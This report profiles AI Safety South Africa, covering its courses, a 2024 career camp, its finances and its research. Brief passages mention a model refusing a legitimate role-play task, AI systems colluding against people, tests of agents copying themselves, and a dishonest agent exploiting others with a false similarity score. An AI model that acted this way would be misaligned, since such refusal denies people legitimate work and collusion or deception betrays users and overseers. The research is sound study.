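# AI Safety South Africa: training AI safety researchers in Cape Town, and what came of it

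## What is AI Safety South Africa, and what is it trying to do?

AI Safety South Africa (AISSA) is a small non-profit in Cape Town that recruits and trains people to work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Benjamin Sturgeon and Leo Hyams founded it as AI Safety Cape Town. It runs part-time courses, reading groups and hackathons. In November 2024 it was the local partner for Condor Camp South Africa, a week-long residential career camp, and from January to April 2026 it ran a research fellowship. Its staff also do some research, partly funded by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models.

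AI safety is the field that tries to understand and prevent the harms that advanced AI systems might cause. Its technical side includes testing whether a model can do something dangerous, and alignment, which means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. The rest of the field, AI governance, deals with laws, standards and institutions. AISSA teaches both, focusing mainly on the worst outcomes. In a profile on Manifund, a website where people ask donors to fund projects, Hyams describes the organisation as "focused on global catastrophic risk from advanced AI".

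### Field-building, and why groups outside the US and UK take it up

Most of AISSA's work is field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of the people in a field rather than doing its research. AISSA does this through courses, camps, fellowships and events. *Work overview*, from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, makes the same distinction. It counts benchmarks and papers as research, and computing resources, funding, teaching materials, workshops and competitions as field-building. *Building the field of AI safety*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's online EA Forum, defines field-building more loosely, as any effort to grow, shape or improve AI safety as an intellectual community. In practice research and field-building overlap, because people learn research by doing it, so a fellowship that trains researchers also produces some research.

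Field-builders usually work from a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how they expect their activities to bring about the result they want. *April 2023*, a report on grants by the Long-Term Future Fund (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives an example. The fund paid $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan, to which the organisers planned to bring about 40 people, half of them AI researchers and half alignment researchers from the US and UK. Caleb Parikh, who assessed the grant, expected the workshop to draw some talented people from other parts of AI into safety and to start collaborations with those already there. Parikh also favoured Japan because, as far as Parikh knew, hardly anyone had done this kind of outreach in Asia's strong academic communities.

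That reason depends on counterfactual impact, the difference a programme makes compared with what its participants would have done without it. If someone finishes a course and takes a job in AI safety, the course deserves credit only to the extent that they would otherwise have done something else or entered the field later. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the course, so organisers often ask participants to guess. In the comments on *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, an EA Forum appeal for a programme that introduces newcomers to research, one former participant guessed that the impact was "probably high", because they knew of no other formal programme that could have taken its place.

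This is easier to argue where programmes are scarce. The Policy Innovation Lab, a research group at Stellenbosch University that has worked with AISSA, observes that much AI safety research still happens at a small number of institutions in the US and Europe. A capable engineer in Cape Town is therefore less likely than one in London to meet somebody who already works in the field. One weakness in the argument is that several of the standard introductory courses run online, so a motivated South African can take one without a local group. The main things a local group can add are people to meet in person, someone to start a project with, and a mentor who knows which jobs exist.

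Apart from the scarcity of talent, another reason for AISSA's work is that decisions about AI affect African countries, but Africans have had a small part in making them. TimesLIVE's *Innovate Africa* (2025), a South African news item based on an interview with Hyams, presents AISSA's work as an attempt to give the continent its own voice in the debate while the technology arrives alongside urgent social and economic needs. AISSA has met the same concern among people who come to its events. For *Reading Group & Discussion*, an evening session, it chose a paper on an African agenda for AI safety, which found concrete AI safety activity in only 26.8% of African states. The paper discusses deepfakes in elections, the shortage of computing power and the disruption of work, and proposes an African AI safety institute.

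These two arguments support somewhat different programmes. A graduate who leaves for a laboratory in London is a success if the problem is a worldwide shortage of safety researchers, but closer to a loss if the problem is Africa's absence from the debate. AISSA has not chosen between the two. On its donation page, it describes its purpose as "developing talent in Southern Africa for AI risk preparedness", on the grounds that private companies are building powerful AI systems that will not be beneficial by default. But its 2026 fellowship recruited worldwide and aimed, among other things, to make Cape Town a global hub for the field.

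### From a workshop to an organisation

The group grew out of the effective altruism community around the University of Cape Town. In 2023 a university group organised a workshop at IndabaX South Africa, the national meeting in a series of African machine-learning conferences. Effective Altruism UCT's web page for the event, *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance*, lists an introductory talk on technical AI safety research by Sturgeon, then an independent researcher. Jonas Kgomo also took part. He had founded Equiano Research Lab, a grassroots African group with a similar aim of training young people for alignment and governance research.

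Sturgeon and Hyams then started AI Safety Cape Town. In a Manifund profile, Sturgeon says the motive was a passion for teaching and for growing the field. An early profile lists Hyams as "Co-Founder and Head of Operations", while Sturgeon was technical lead. They began with workshops, then piloted AI Safety Fundamentals, a part-time reading and discussion course. Its curriculum was by BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people for the field. Neither founder's profile includes a founding date, but the group existed by November 2024, when it worked on Condor Camp.

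By June 2025 the group had taken a national name, AI Safety South Africa, and was inviting applications for courses in Johannesburg, Pretoria and Stellenbosch as well as in Cape Town and online. Hyams's title is now "Founder and Executive Director", without the earlier "Co-", and Sturgeon is now strategic director.

In 2026 a third name appeared, the Cape Institute for Safe AI. In May, the group's page on Every.org, a website that collects donations for charities, was titled AI Safety South Africa, though its web address still contained the original Cape Town name. By November, a page for the Cape Institute for Safe AI had the same mission statement, word for word, and the same host organisation, so the two pages almost certainly belong to one group. It is unclear whether the group has renamed itself completely, since no announcement has come to light and other organisations have kept using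 the name AI Safety South Africa. *Research Manager*, a job advertisement from Principles of Intelligence in August 2026, lists AI Safety South Africa as the local support for another fellowship in Cape Town, and Hyams's own Manifund profile still used that name in early December.

### The path from first contact to a post

AISSA's theory of change is easiest to see in the order of its programmes, which together make a path from curiosity to a career.

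People first encounter AI Safety South Africa at events that require little commitment. At the reading group on the African agenda, people read the paper in silence for 45 minutes and discussed it for another 45, so nobody had to prepare. A hackathon takes more effort. AI Safety South Africa's *AISSA x Apart* describes a weekend event with the research organisation Apart Research, which invited people to build prototypes of defences against threats from AI. Thirteen people attended, and lunch was free.

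The next step is a course, which takes considerably more commitment. The alignment and governance courses of June 2025 each lasted 12 weeks, and a course on the economic impact of AI lasted 10. AISSA advised applicants to spend about an hour on the form. It asked about their background and how they might contribute, so it sorted people by motivation as well as knowledge.

After the course, a participant needs a project, because an employer can't judge much from a reading course alone. Some work on a question with a more experienced researcher. A few go on to full-time research under a mentor, which the fellowship offered. The last step is a job or a research post. Hyams says the people AISSA has supported include a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, a fellow at MATS (a programme that pairs new researchers with established ones) and people who have published papers at major AI conferences.

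Each stage rests on an assumption that could fail. People who enjoy an evening's discussion may not want 12 weeks of reading, and people who finish the reading may not be able to do research. AISSA has least control over whether there will be jobs for its graduates. The fellowship's funding appeal on Manifund mentions growing demand for AI safety researchers at the universities of Cape Town, the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, but doesn't give a number of openings. If the demand is small, graduates will have to compete for jobs abroad, and the scheme will do more to ease the worldwide shortage of researchers than to help Africa.

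Careers do not always follow this order either. Jaco Du Toit, a machine-learning engineer in Cape Town, worked from January to March 2025 on a UK AISI scheme that paid for new tests of AI agents. In February Du Toit started a course by the Center for AI Safety, and in March joined Hyams and another researcher, Sam Brown, on a study of early signs of dangerous capabilities in AI agents. Du Toit therefore began practical work before taking a course, and the course was not run by AISSA. AISSA contributed a collaborator and a community, but judging how much of the outcome it caused would require knowing what Du Toit would have worked on without them.

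### People and money

Hyams, the executive director, handles partnerships, strategy and project management, and mentors newcomers. He is also a machine-learning research engineer and takes contract work and research grants alongside the job. Sturgeon, the strategic director, now has a mainly advisory role, and he sat on the fellowship's advisory committee. He researches agency, both in AI systems and in the people whom powerful AI may affect. He has studied for a master's degree in applied mathematics at the University of Cape Town under Jonathan Shock, who directs the university's AI initiative. The initiative later became a partner in the fellowship.

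Imaan Khadir, the operations generalist, ran the core operations of two of the group's AI Safety Fundamentals courses. Khadir is also director of Effective Altruism South Africa and has taught AI governance for BlueDot Impact. Tegan Green, whose earlier career included project management in the film industry, curates events and organises the Cape Town meetup for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Claude Formanek, a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town, joined the team for the fellowship as research manager, and Charl Botha joined as a specialist. Several of these people hold posts in related organisations, which gives a small group useful contacts but also means that the local community depends on a few individuals.

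By late 2025 AISSA had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, for general support, which it can spend on whatever it needs. The $134,000 that UK AISI awarded, by contrast, was a project grant for research on evaluating AI models. Hyams has not said what period the $117,000 covers, so the annual amount is unclear, but it is a large sum for African field-building. AI Safety East Africa, a volunteer group that trained 40 learners in 2025, was seeking $5,000 in early 2026 to stay in operation, according to its organiser Mercy Kyalo.

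AISSA had less money at the start. In *Paying our teaching assistants for an AISF course*, Hyams asked donors on Manifund for $220 for each of the 18 volunteers who had led discussions on the pilot course, just under $4,000 in all. The appeal raised nothing. At the time, the group had what Hyams called a small field-building grant from Open Philanthropy.

Donations reach AISSA through Ashgro, its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a registered organisation that receives and holds money for a project and handles its accounts and legal compliance, in return for a fee. This lets a small team accept grants without first setting up its own charity in the donor's country. The fellowship's budget put 8% towards fiscal sponsorship, or about $1,640 of the $20,500 that each fellow cost.

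### Who has written about the group

Information about AISSA comes from funding pages, partners' reports and event pages, nearly all written by the group itself or by organisations that work with it. The funding pages give the most detail on staff, budgets and aims, but they are written to persuade donors. The fullest account of the fellowship is *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, published in June 2026 by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which helped pay for the programme. Event pages are reliable for dates, topics and rough attendance, but don't cover what happened afterwards. For AISSA's *Community Update & Lightning Talks*, Hyams and Green prepared a review of the group's work in 2025 and its plans for 2026, and 15 people attended.

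Participants such as Du Toit have their own web pages, which help to check who worked with whom. There is little press coverage beyond the TimesLIVE interview, and no outside evaluator has published an assessment. Facts such as the length of a course or the size of a grant are probably right, since partners and funders would notice an error. Judgements of how well the programmes went deserve more caution, because some come from the people who ran them. Hyams, for example, was reporting to donors on his own programme when he wrote on Manifund that the fellowship had been "a great success".

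## What did the courses and the 2024 camp achieve?

AISSA has reached far more people through its courses than through the 2024 camp, but it has published much less about what course participants did afterwards. By late 2025 it had run two AI Safety Fundamentals courses with more than 100 participants each, according to the fellowship's funding appeal on Manifund. The camp had 24 participants, and its main organiser published their survey answers, their next steps and the camp's costs.

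### How the courses worked

BlueDot Impact lets local groups run versions of its courses, using its public curriculum and session plans. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course* describes BlueDot's own 2024 version of the governance course, in which participants read and discuss for eight weeks and then work on a project for four. Each week of the taught part includes two or three hours of reading and a two-hour video call with a facilitator and about five other participants. Participants can earn one certificate for the taught part and another for a project. They don't have to pay, although each place costs BlueDot roughly £600.

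AISSA's own 12-week courses in mid-2025 probably ran in much the same way, but AISSA has not published a timetable for them or a syllabus for its course on the economic impact of AI.

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*, written for the alignment course of March 2024, sets out the teaching almost minute by minute. The group first meets for 80 minutes to get acquainted and agree on rules for discussion. Seven weekly sessions of an hour and 50 minutes follow. The first two cover the future of AI and the basic arguments about safety. The next three are technical and cover training models on human or AI feedback, supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, and mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Participants then turn to governance and to how they might contribute, and spend the last four sessions on their projects.

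Participants spend most of the session time on activities rather than lectures. In the first week, they imagine that they alone know a company will release an extremely capable AI system in 24 hours, and have to agree on a plan. Partway through, the facilitator announces that North Korea has stolen the model. In the second week, each participant teaches a partner about a real case in which an AI system did something its makers had not intended, and the partner then has to explain it to the whole group from memory.

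Hyams reported that 76 participants completed the pilot course in Cape Town, about four for each volunteer facilitator. Hyams tried to raise money to pay the volunteers but failed. The payment would have come to about $9 an hour over 12 two-hour sessions, not counting preparation. There is no evidence that AISSA ever paid them.

A local group can also replace the video call with an in-person meeting. BAISH's *AI Safety Fundamentals* describes a group in Buenos Aires that does this with BlueDot's alignment material. Participants read at home and meet for two and a half hours on Friday afternoons. AISSA offered its 2025 alignment and governance courses in person in four cities, but the economics course only in Cape Town and online. It has not said whether enough people enrolled in each city to form a group.

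AI Safety South Africa accepted applications for that round until 19 June and aimed to reply by 25 June, five days before the alignment and governance courses began. People could apply for more than one course on the same form. AISSA hasn't published the number of applicants or its selection criteria, so it is hard to tell how selective the courses were.

### How many people finished

The only completion figure AISSA has published is for the pilot, which 76 people completed. Hyams did not say how many had started. If the pilot was one of the two courses with more than 100 participants, at most about three-quarters of its participants finished. There are no enrolment or completion figures for the 2025 round.

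For comparison, Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, found that 67% of participants in BlueDot's course attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a project, up from 36% in the March 2024 round and 17% in February 2023. For courses run by local groups, *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer local organizer sign ups open*, an invitation to groups to join a shared programme, gives a completion rate of 63% in earlier rounds. AISSA's pilot may have done as well as these or better, but that depends on what Hyams counted as completing, since attending to the end is much easier than submitting a project.

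Finishing a course also doesn't make someone a researcher. Jones judged that BlueDot's participants had learned the main techniques well, but their ability to tell good research ideas from bad had usually only improved from "poor" to "okay". Some hadn't understood why BlueDot was so concerned about catastrophic risks. Several people found that 20 hours wasn't enough for a substantial project. Jones also found that falling attendance left some discussion groups so small that BlueDot had to break them up. That would be a worse problem for in-person groups in four cities, because a group in Pretoria can't easily merge with one in Stellenbosch.

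According to the fellowship's appeal on Manifund, Hyams has supported at least 10 people in major decisions to move into AI safety, but the appeal does not connect those decisions to the courses. Even if all 10 had taken one, they would make up less than 5% of the 200 or more participants in the two large courses. That could still be a good result for a part-time course, because one person who would never have entered the field without it might do decades of useful work. But nobody has published what the other participants went on to do, or what these 10 would have done without AISSA.

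### Condor Camp South Africa

The Condor Initiative, which ran the camp, had already held three camps for Brazilian university students. Its main backer, Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant of $652,465 for the Brazilian programme, according to Good Ventures' *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024*. The Condor Initiative budgeted about $70,000 for South Africa. It committed $50,000 and asked donors on Manifund for another $25,000, but raised only $656 there.

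The plan was for 22 students to spend seven full days together, with four international speakers and two local ones. The programme included lectures on technical alignment and governance, career workshops, short talks by the students, exercises with the speakers as mentors, and a project for students to develop. The Condor Initiative has not published a day-by-day timetable, but its third Brazilian camp seems to have been similar. *Condor Camp*, an account by FGV, a Brazilian university that sent seven students, describes lectures, career panels, and "office hours" in which participants could consult the experts. Participants also drafted projects to finish at home.

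AI Safety Cape Town's main task was to support the students after the camp. The Condor Initiative would bring them together for a week, and the local group would then help them build skills, find openings and keep applying. Carmen Csilla Medina, Condor's director, reported that the local organisers also took on more of the camp's operations because a member of the Condor team had left.

Medina published the results as percentages of the 24 participants, which makes some small numbers look larger. Eight people (a third) applied to entry-level programmes such as Impact Academy and a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. All eight passed the initial screening, which suggests that the camp attracted capable people. Two people (8%) reached later stages, but Medina did not report that either won a place.

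Another two people (8%) joined evaluation work for UK AISI through AI Safety Cape Town. Six (a quarter) were working on AI safety community-building. They founded what Medina called the first university AI safety groups. Four campers were involved at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and two at Stellenbosch. Medina did not say whether the same people appear in more than one category, so between eight and 16 of the 24 had taken at least one of these steps, and at least eight had taken none.

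### What the survey measured

Campers answered questions before and after the camp about what might keep them out of AI safety. The number who mentioned a lack of knowledge fell by almost half, while the number who mentioned funding doubled.

| Perceived barrier | Before the camp | After the camp |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 15 | 8 |
| Lack of contacts | 11 | 9 |
| Unclear career path | 11 | 8 |
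| Funding | 5 | 10 |

Medina gave the 15 as 60% and the eight as 32%, so both percentages are out of 25, although the camp had 24 participants. Seven people gave the camp three out of five when comparing it with similar programmes. Medina reported them as 38.89%, so 18 people must have answered, and at least six campers are missing from that result. These gaps don't change the overall picture, but each person in a group this small accounts for about four percentage points, so the reported 12% increase in career goals related to AI safety is probably only three people.

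A more basic weakness of the before-and-after survey is that it recorded how campers felt rather than testing what they knew. Almost anyone who spends a week listening to experts will feel better informed afterwards. The campers had also just spent the week with the organisers, so some may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted, and enthusiasm at the end of a residential camp may not last. Medina published only totals, so readers can't tell how many campers changed their minds in each direction.

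The increase in worry about funding is more believable, because it isn't a result organisers would hope for. Campers most likely became more worried because they learned how the field works and how hard it is to get paid for AI safety research in South Africa. If so, the camp gave them a more accurate view of their prospects, but it also revealed a funding problem that more teaching cannot solve.

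Campers gave the camp 4.71 out of five overall, and 83% would recommend it to friends. Compared with similar programmes, they rated it 4.06 on average. Seven of the 18 people gave it a three, meaning they thought it about the same as the alternatives they knew. The other 11 must have averaged about 4.7, so most campers thought it better.

### What the camp cost

Medina gave the camp's total cost as $61,004, or about $2,540 for each of the 24 participants. But the listed items add up to about $66,436, or about $2,770 each. The first four items come to within $4 of the stated total, so Medina may have left the later ones out of the sum by mistake. Either way, the camp cost more than three times as much per person as a BlueDot course. The list leaves out the salaries of the Condor Initiative's own staff, so the full cost was probably higher.

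Medina described the costs as "significantly lower" than planned, although venue and catering cost nearly $6,000 more than originally budgeted. The largest saving seems to have come from $8,000 that the Condor Initiative had set aside for grants to campers' projects after the camp, since no such grants appear on the list. It may have paid them from another budget. If it dropped them, it lost one of the main safeguards its proposal had offered against campers becoming interested and then doing nothing. The loss would have mattered more because the group's worries about money had just doubled.

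### How much of this did the camp cause?

Medina's figures describe what campers did after the camp, and some campers would have done the same things anyway. Students who apply to spend a week on careers in AI safety are already more likely than their classmates to apply for a fellowship in the field. The best available comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed a place, but the Condor Initiative didn't report what those applicants did next.

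The follow-up was also short. A copy of the Manifund page from early April 2025 contains the results, so Medina collected them within about five months of the camp. That is enough time to apply for a fellowship or start a student group, but not to see whether the fellowship leads to a job or the group lasts. The Condor Initiative had expected campers to be applying for opportunities within six to 12 months, and no later follow-up has been found. The organisers also chose which outcomes to report, and they had an interest in showing donors that the camp had worked.

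The Condor Initiative anticipated the objection that its camp might make no difference, so it planned to choose students who were new to AI safety. This was sensible, because newcomers are less likely to enter the field without help. But Medina didn't report how many of the 24 were newcomers, and some were not. At least one had started BlueDot's alignment course two months earlier. *Retrospective for Inaugural EA SA Summit 2024* reports that two volunteers from that October summit of South Africa's effective altruism community also applied to the camp, and they may already have known something about the subject.

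The organisers also had evidence from Brazil, where 82% of participants at their third camp thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that they would have achieved similar outcomes without it. The Condor Initiative did not say how many people answered. According to FGV, that camp had 17 places for Brazilians, so the 82% could be as few as nine people out of 11, or 14 out of 17. Some participants were not newcomers. *1 year update on impactRIO*, from an AI safety group in Rio de Janeiro, reports that 11 of its organisers and members applied to Condor Camp and five got in. If one of the five later did some community-building, the group in Rio may deserve as much credit as the camp.

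The 82% figure shows that most respondents believed the camp had mattered to them. If they had said they would have done the same things anyway, the case for the camp would be very weak. But people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, especially when they have just enjoyed a free week with the organisers who are asking. They may not think of the online course or the other camp they would have found a few months later. "Similar outcomes" could also mean a new job for one person and a new reading list for another, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the difference was.

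Funders know about these problems but use such answers anyway, because they have little else. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which draws on a funder's 2023 survey of what had influenced people's careers, says the funder tries to correct for some of the distortions. A person's history can also make a self-report more convincing. *Contributors* includes a short biography of José Pedro Faustino, a student in São Paulo who first heard about AI safety at Condor Camp, then won a grant to study deep learning and taught a programme for the camp's alumni. The camp quite likely caused at least the start of that career, though one success can't show how often this happens.

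Longer follow-ups in Brazil suggest that few campers get a job in the field quickly. The Condor Initiative contacted one group after six months and another after 12, and 70% replied. It reported that 4% held AI safety positions, 23% had done some research in the field and 25% were working on community-building. If the South Africans did equally well, about one of the 24 would have had a position within a year.

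The two student groups may therefore prove to be the camp's most important result. In the funder's survey, 25% of the 329 respondents named a university group among the four biggest influences on them, more than named anything else. The groups are also easier to credit to the camp than its other results, since Medina reports that neither university had an AI safety group before. By June 2025 AISSA was offering courses in both Johannesburg and Stellenbosch, where a student group could have helped it find participants. Medina was writing too early to know how many members the groups would attract, or whether they would survive after their founders graduated.

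## What research came out of the group?

By November 2026, AISSA's staff and fellows had produced at least four papers. One came from work in 2025 on testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps). The other three came from AISSA's 2026 programme, the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship.

### Testing AI agents

In 2025 Hyams led a team of four that completed four bounties for UK AISI, according to the fellowship's appeal on Manifund. A bounty here is a payment for a finished new test of what AI agents can do. AISSA has not described the tests. No published results are known from the $134,000 grant that UK AISI's Challenge Fund awarded for research on evaluating AI models.

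The main public result from this period is *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a paper by Brown, Du Toit and colleagues for a workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers looked for a cheaper way to predict whether an agent could do dangerous things on its own. Long, realistic tasks may be the best test, but they are expensive to build and run. They also require many skills at once, which makes it hard to predict when agents will start to succeed.

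Brown and colleagues hypothesized that success on long tasks depends on simpler abilities, including persistence, dexterity and adaptability. To measure these abilities, they designed short tests that a program can generate, and compared agents' scores with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems to fix. Scores on a simple adaptability test, taken from developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. Three other short tests had correlations above 0.8. One test took only about 10 steps, but its results closely tracked those of many tests that took hundreds.

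A correlation of 0.95 means that the short test accounts for about 90% of the variation in SWE-bench scores among the agents tested. It doesn't show that adaptability makes agents good at programming, because stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so two unrelated tests can correlate strongly. The result would be more convincing if the adaptability test predicted SWE-bench scores better than a general measure of a model's ability did. The team's forecasts of SWE-bench scores were correct only within large error bars, and SWE-bench measures programming rather than anything dangerous. Brown and colleagues called the results preliminary and suggested testing more models.

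AISSA can claim only part of the credit for the paper. Hyams is the lead author according to the Manifund appeal, but the conference lists Samuel Brown first, then Du Toit, Hyams and Daniil Anisimov.

### One path into research

Du Toit started BlueDot's alignment course in September 2024 and attended Condor Camp in November, before the bounty work and the project with Hyams and Brown. These steps took about six months in all, in roughly the order that AISSA's theory of change would predict. At AISSA's community event at the end of 2025, Du Toit spoke about efficient ways to test whether agents can copy themselves and adapt without human help.

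This path shows that someone in Cape Town could go from an introductory course to a co-authored workshop paper in just over a year, and that the local group had real work to offer after the camp. Du Toit was probably one of the two campers whose UK AISI evaluation work Medina reported on Manifund.

But Du Toit already had a master's degree in computer science from Stellenbosch University, with a thesis on language models, and had signed up for the BlueDot course before the camp. Du Toit therefore started with much of the necessary skill and interest. One success also can't show how many people with similar degrees took the same first steps and then stopped.

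### How the fellowship worked

Cooperative AI is the study of how to get good outcomes for everyone when AI systems, or the people using them, have different interests. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players can each pay $2 to give the other $3. If both pay, each gains $1. But whatever the other player does, refusing saves $2, so two purely selfish players both refuse and gain nothing. AI agents that trade or negotiate for different users could fail to cooperate for the same reason.

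Fellows could also work on preventing AI systems from colluding against people, on tools that help people cooperate, or on gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over more decisions.

AISSA ran the programme, and the Cooperative AI Foundation provided funding, research oversight and access to its network of mentors. The programme took its method from the fellowships of PIBBSS (also known as Principles of Intelligence), and PIBBSS helped with operations. The University of Cape Town's AI Initiative provided institutional infrastructure and research positions. The budget included some money for office space, so the university may not have provided all the space. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave money, and the cloud company Lambda provided computing power.

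The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places for anyone from outstanding undergraduates to professors. More than 1,000 people applied, and 10 became fellows. The acceptance rate of about 1% suggests that the fellows were strong, but it also reflects an attractive offer of $3,000 a month, accommodation and flights from anywhere in the world.

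The programme began with a retreat. Fellows then worked on their projects with mentors such as Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. Research managers in Cape Town gave them guidance and career coaching. On 27 March several fellows presented their work at Stellenbosch University, in a workshop AISSA ran with the Policy Innovation Lab. One of them, Yves Bicker, was using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to study helpful dispositions in AI. The fellowship ended in April with talks and a poster session at the University of Cape Town.

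### What it cost

The organisers budgeted about $20,500 for each fellow. The percentages in the Manifund appeal give these amounts:

| Item | Share | Amount per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 |
| Accommodation, meals and travel | 19% | $3,895 |
| Research managers' salaries | 9% | $1,845 |
| Fiscal sponsorship | 8% | $1,640 |
| Buffer | 6% | $1,230 |
| Other overhead and memorabilia | 5% | $1,025 |
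| Computing and office space | 4% | $820 |
| Retreat | 3% | $615 |

Nearly two-thirds of the money went on fellows' stipends and living and travel costs. The stipend line fits the advertised $3,000 a month, or $9,000 over three months. There is no line for mentors, so they either worked for free or were paid from elsewhere. The overhead line would have been too small to pay AISSA's operations staff for long, so the group's general funding probably covered part of the true cost.

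In autumn 2025 the organisers had $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a conditional pledge of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation. That was enough for six fellows at $20,500 each. They wanted 12 to 15, which would have cost $246,000 to $307,500. The 10 they hosted would have cost $205,000 at the planned rate.

The organisers called the small cohort their most urgent risk. They argued that fellows learn from and support each other, and that a larger group would leave behind a more useful international network. Ten fellows was below their ideal, but it allowed 45 possible pairs, compared with 15 among six fellows and 105 among fifteen. Most pairs will never work together, and each extra fellow also needs a mentor's time.

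### Habermolt

Two fellows, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, built Habermolt, a public website where AI agents take part in group decisions on behalf of people who are absent. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through open discussions and joins one if it judges that its notes are good enough. It then writes an opinion for the user. The participating agents also write statements that the group might agree on, and each agent ranks them. The site picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs. Users can change their agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time.

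Low and colleagues analysed the site when it had gathered 2,404 opinions from 159 agents in 140 discussions. Agents working only from their notes tended to write similar things. Their opinions in the same discussion had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for agents that had first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The language model's tendencies may have obscured the users' views, though only 33 opinions came from topic interviews.

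Low and colleagues also compared 10 ways of producing a group statement. They concluded that there is a trade-off between representing the agents well and being specific enough to act on. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because the judges were AI models and they disagreed. One method asked a language model to read all the opinions and write something specific. GPT-5.4 mini judged the resulting statements more representative than a plain baseline in 26% of clear verdicts, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 87%. The test covered only 10 discussions, and no users rated the statements.

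The most important finding was that people rarely checked what their agents had written. Only eight of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, admit that they designed revision as an afterthought and later decided it mattered most. They think people won't correct an agent if the discussion has no real consequences. If so, a city council using Habermolt might see far more corrections, but it has not yet been tested that way.

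### Sharing private information

Omer Ebead's project looked at when someone should hand over private information. The Cooperative AI Foundation described the version he presented in April as a framework for testing AI agents. By November, the project had become a way to simulate how different kinds of people respond to requests. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) starts from the idea that privacy depends on the setting. For example, it can be appropriate to share a bank account number with a billing office, which may need it to pay a refund.

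They had language models play two characters in a text conversation, one with private information and the other trying to get it. The main experiments used 36 scenarios, 12 each for home addresses, bank account numbers and personal identifiers such as Social Security numbers. The table illustrates the four situations with requests for a shopper's address and gives the results for each situation in the basic set-up.

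| Who asks for the address | Right response | What happened in such cases |
|---|---|---|
| Another shopper, while discussing laptops | Refuse | Always refused |
| A shopper who works for a courier, in the same discussion | Refuse | Mostly refused |
| The shop's marketing team, after a purchase | Refuse | Shared more often than with the courier worker |
| The shop's delivery team, after a purchase | Share | Always shared |

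A character can't get a perfect score by refusing everything, because the test includes a case where sharing is right. The characters had the most trouble when the need for the information was real but the wrong person was asking. In one scenario, a student who was owed a refund gave bank details to a fellow student instead of the billing office. All four language models in the main comparison made this kind of mistake.

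Personality also affected what the characters disclosed. Characters with trusting memories gave away information that nobody needed, while sceptical ones sometimes refused people who were entitled to it. A fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wouldn't play the characters at all, even when the request was legitimate.

The pattern resembles real scams, in which criminals exploit a genuine need such as a loan payment. But the study used language models acting as people, so the results can't show how often real people would be fooled. Ebead and colleagues acknowledge that the activities and roles also differed between the four situations, so the results can't be attributed to one or two features alone.

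### Cooperation between similar models

Akash Kundu studied whether AI agents cooperate more when they learn they are alike. If two agents nearly always make the same choice, one that refuses to pay in the $2-for-$3 game should expect the other to refuse too. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Under evidential decision theory, an agent weighs what its choice reveals about the other player's choice, while under causal decision theory it weighs only what its choice brings about.

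In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested nine language models. They told each model how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, and recorded 10 decisions at each level. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o almost never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When given the scores, six models went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating once similarity reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and never at higher levels.

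Kundu and colleagues also worked out when cooperation would be stable. They use *b* for the chance that the other player will copy a change of strategy. In the $2-for-$3 game, suppose both players are paying and one considers stopping. Stopping saves $2 but carries a chance *b* of losing the other player's $3, so the expected loss is 3*b* dollars. The player gains by stopping only if *b* is less than two-thirds. When *b* is zero, the theory gives the usual result that both refuse, and when *b* is one, both players choose whatever is best if everyone does it.

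In the experiments, it hardly mattered what the similarity score measured, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to random scores. A dishonest agent might therefore use a false score to persuade another agent to cooperate and then exploit that agent. Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players.

### Outputs and outcomes

The fellowship's immediate outputs were the research posters, the Habermolt website and the closing event. AI Safety South Africa's *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship Closing Showcase* lists 84 people as attending the event. AISSA also produced an impact report. These show that fellows finished and presented their projects, but not that other researchers found the work useful.

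The papers are better evidence. Low and Duys published theirs in May 2026, Kundu's followed in August, and Ebead's in November. The programme of ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, includes *HABERMOLT* and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, though it is unclear whether each was in the main conference or a workshop, where acceptance is usually easier. Tewolde, who co-wrote Kundu's paper, builds on it in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, treating it as an early part of a wider research agenda.

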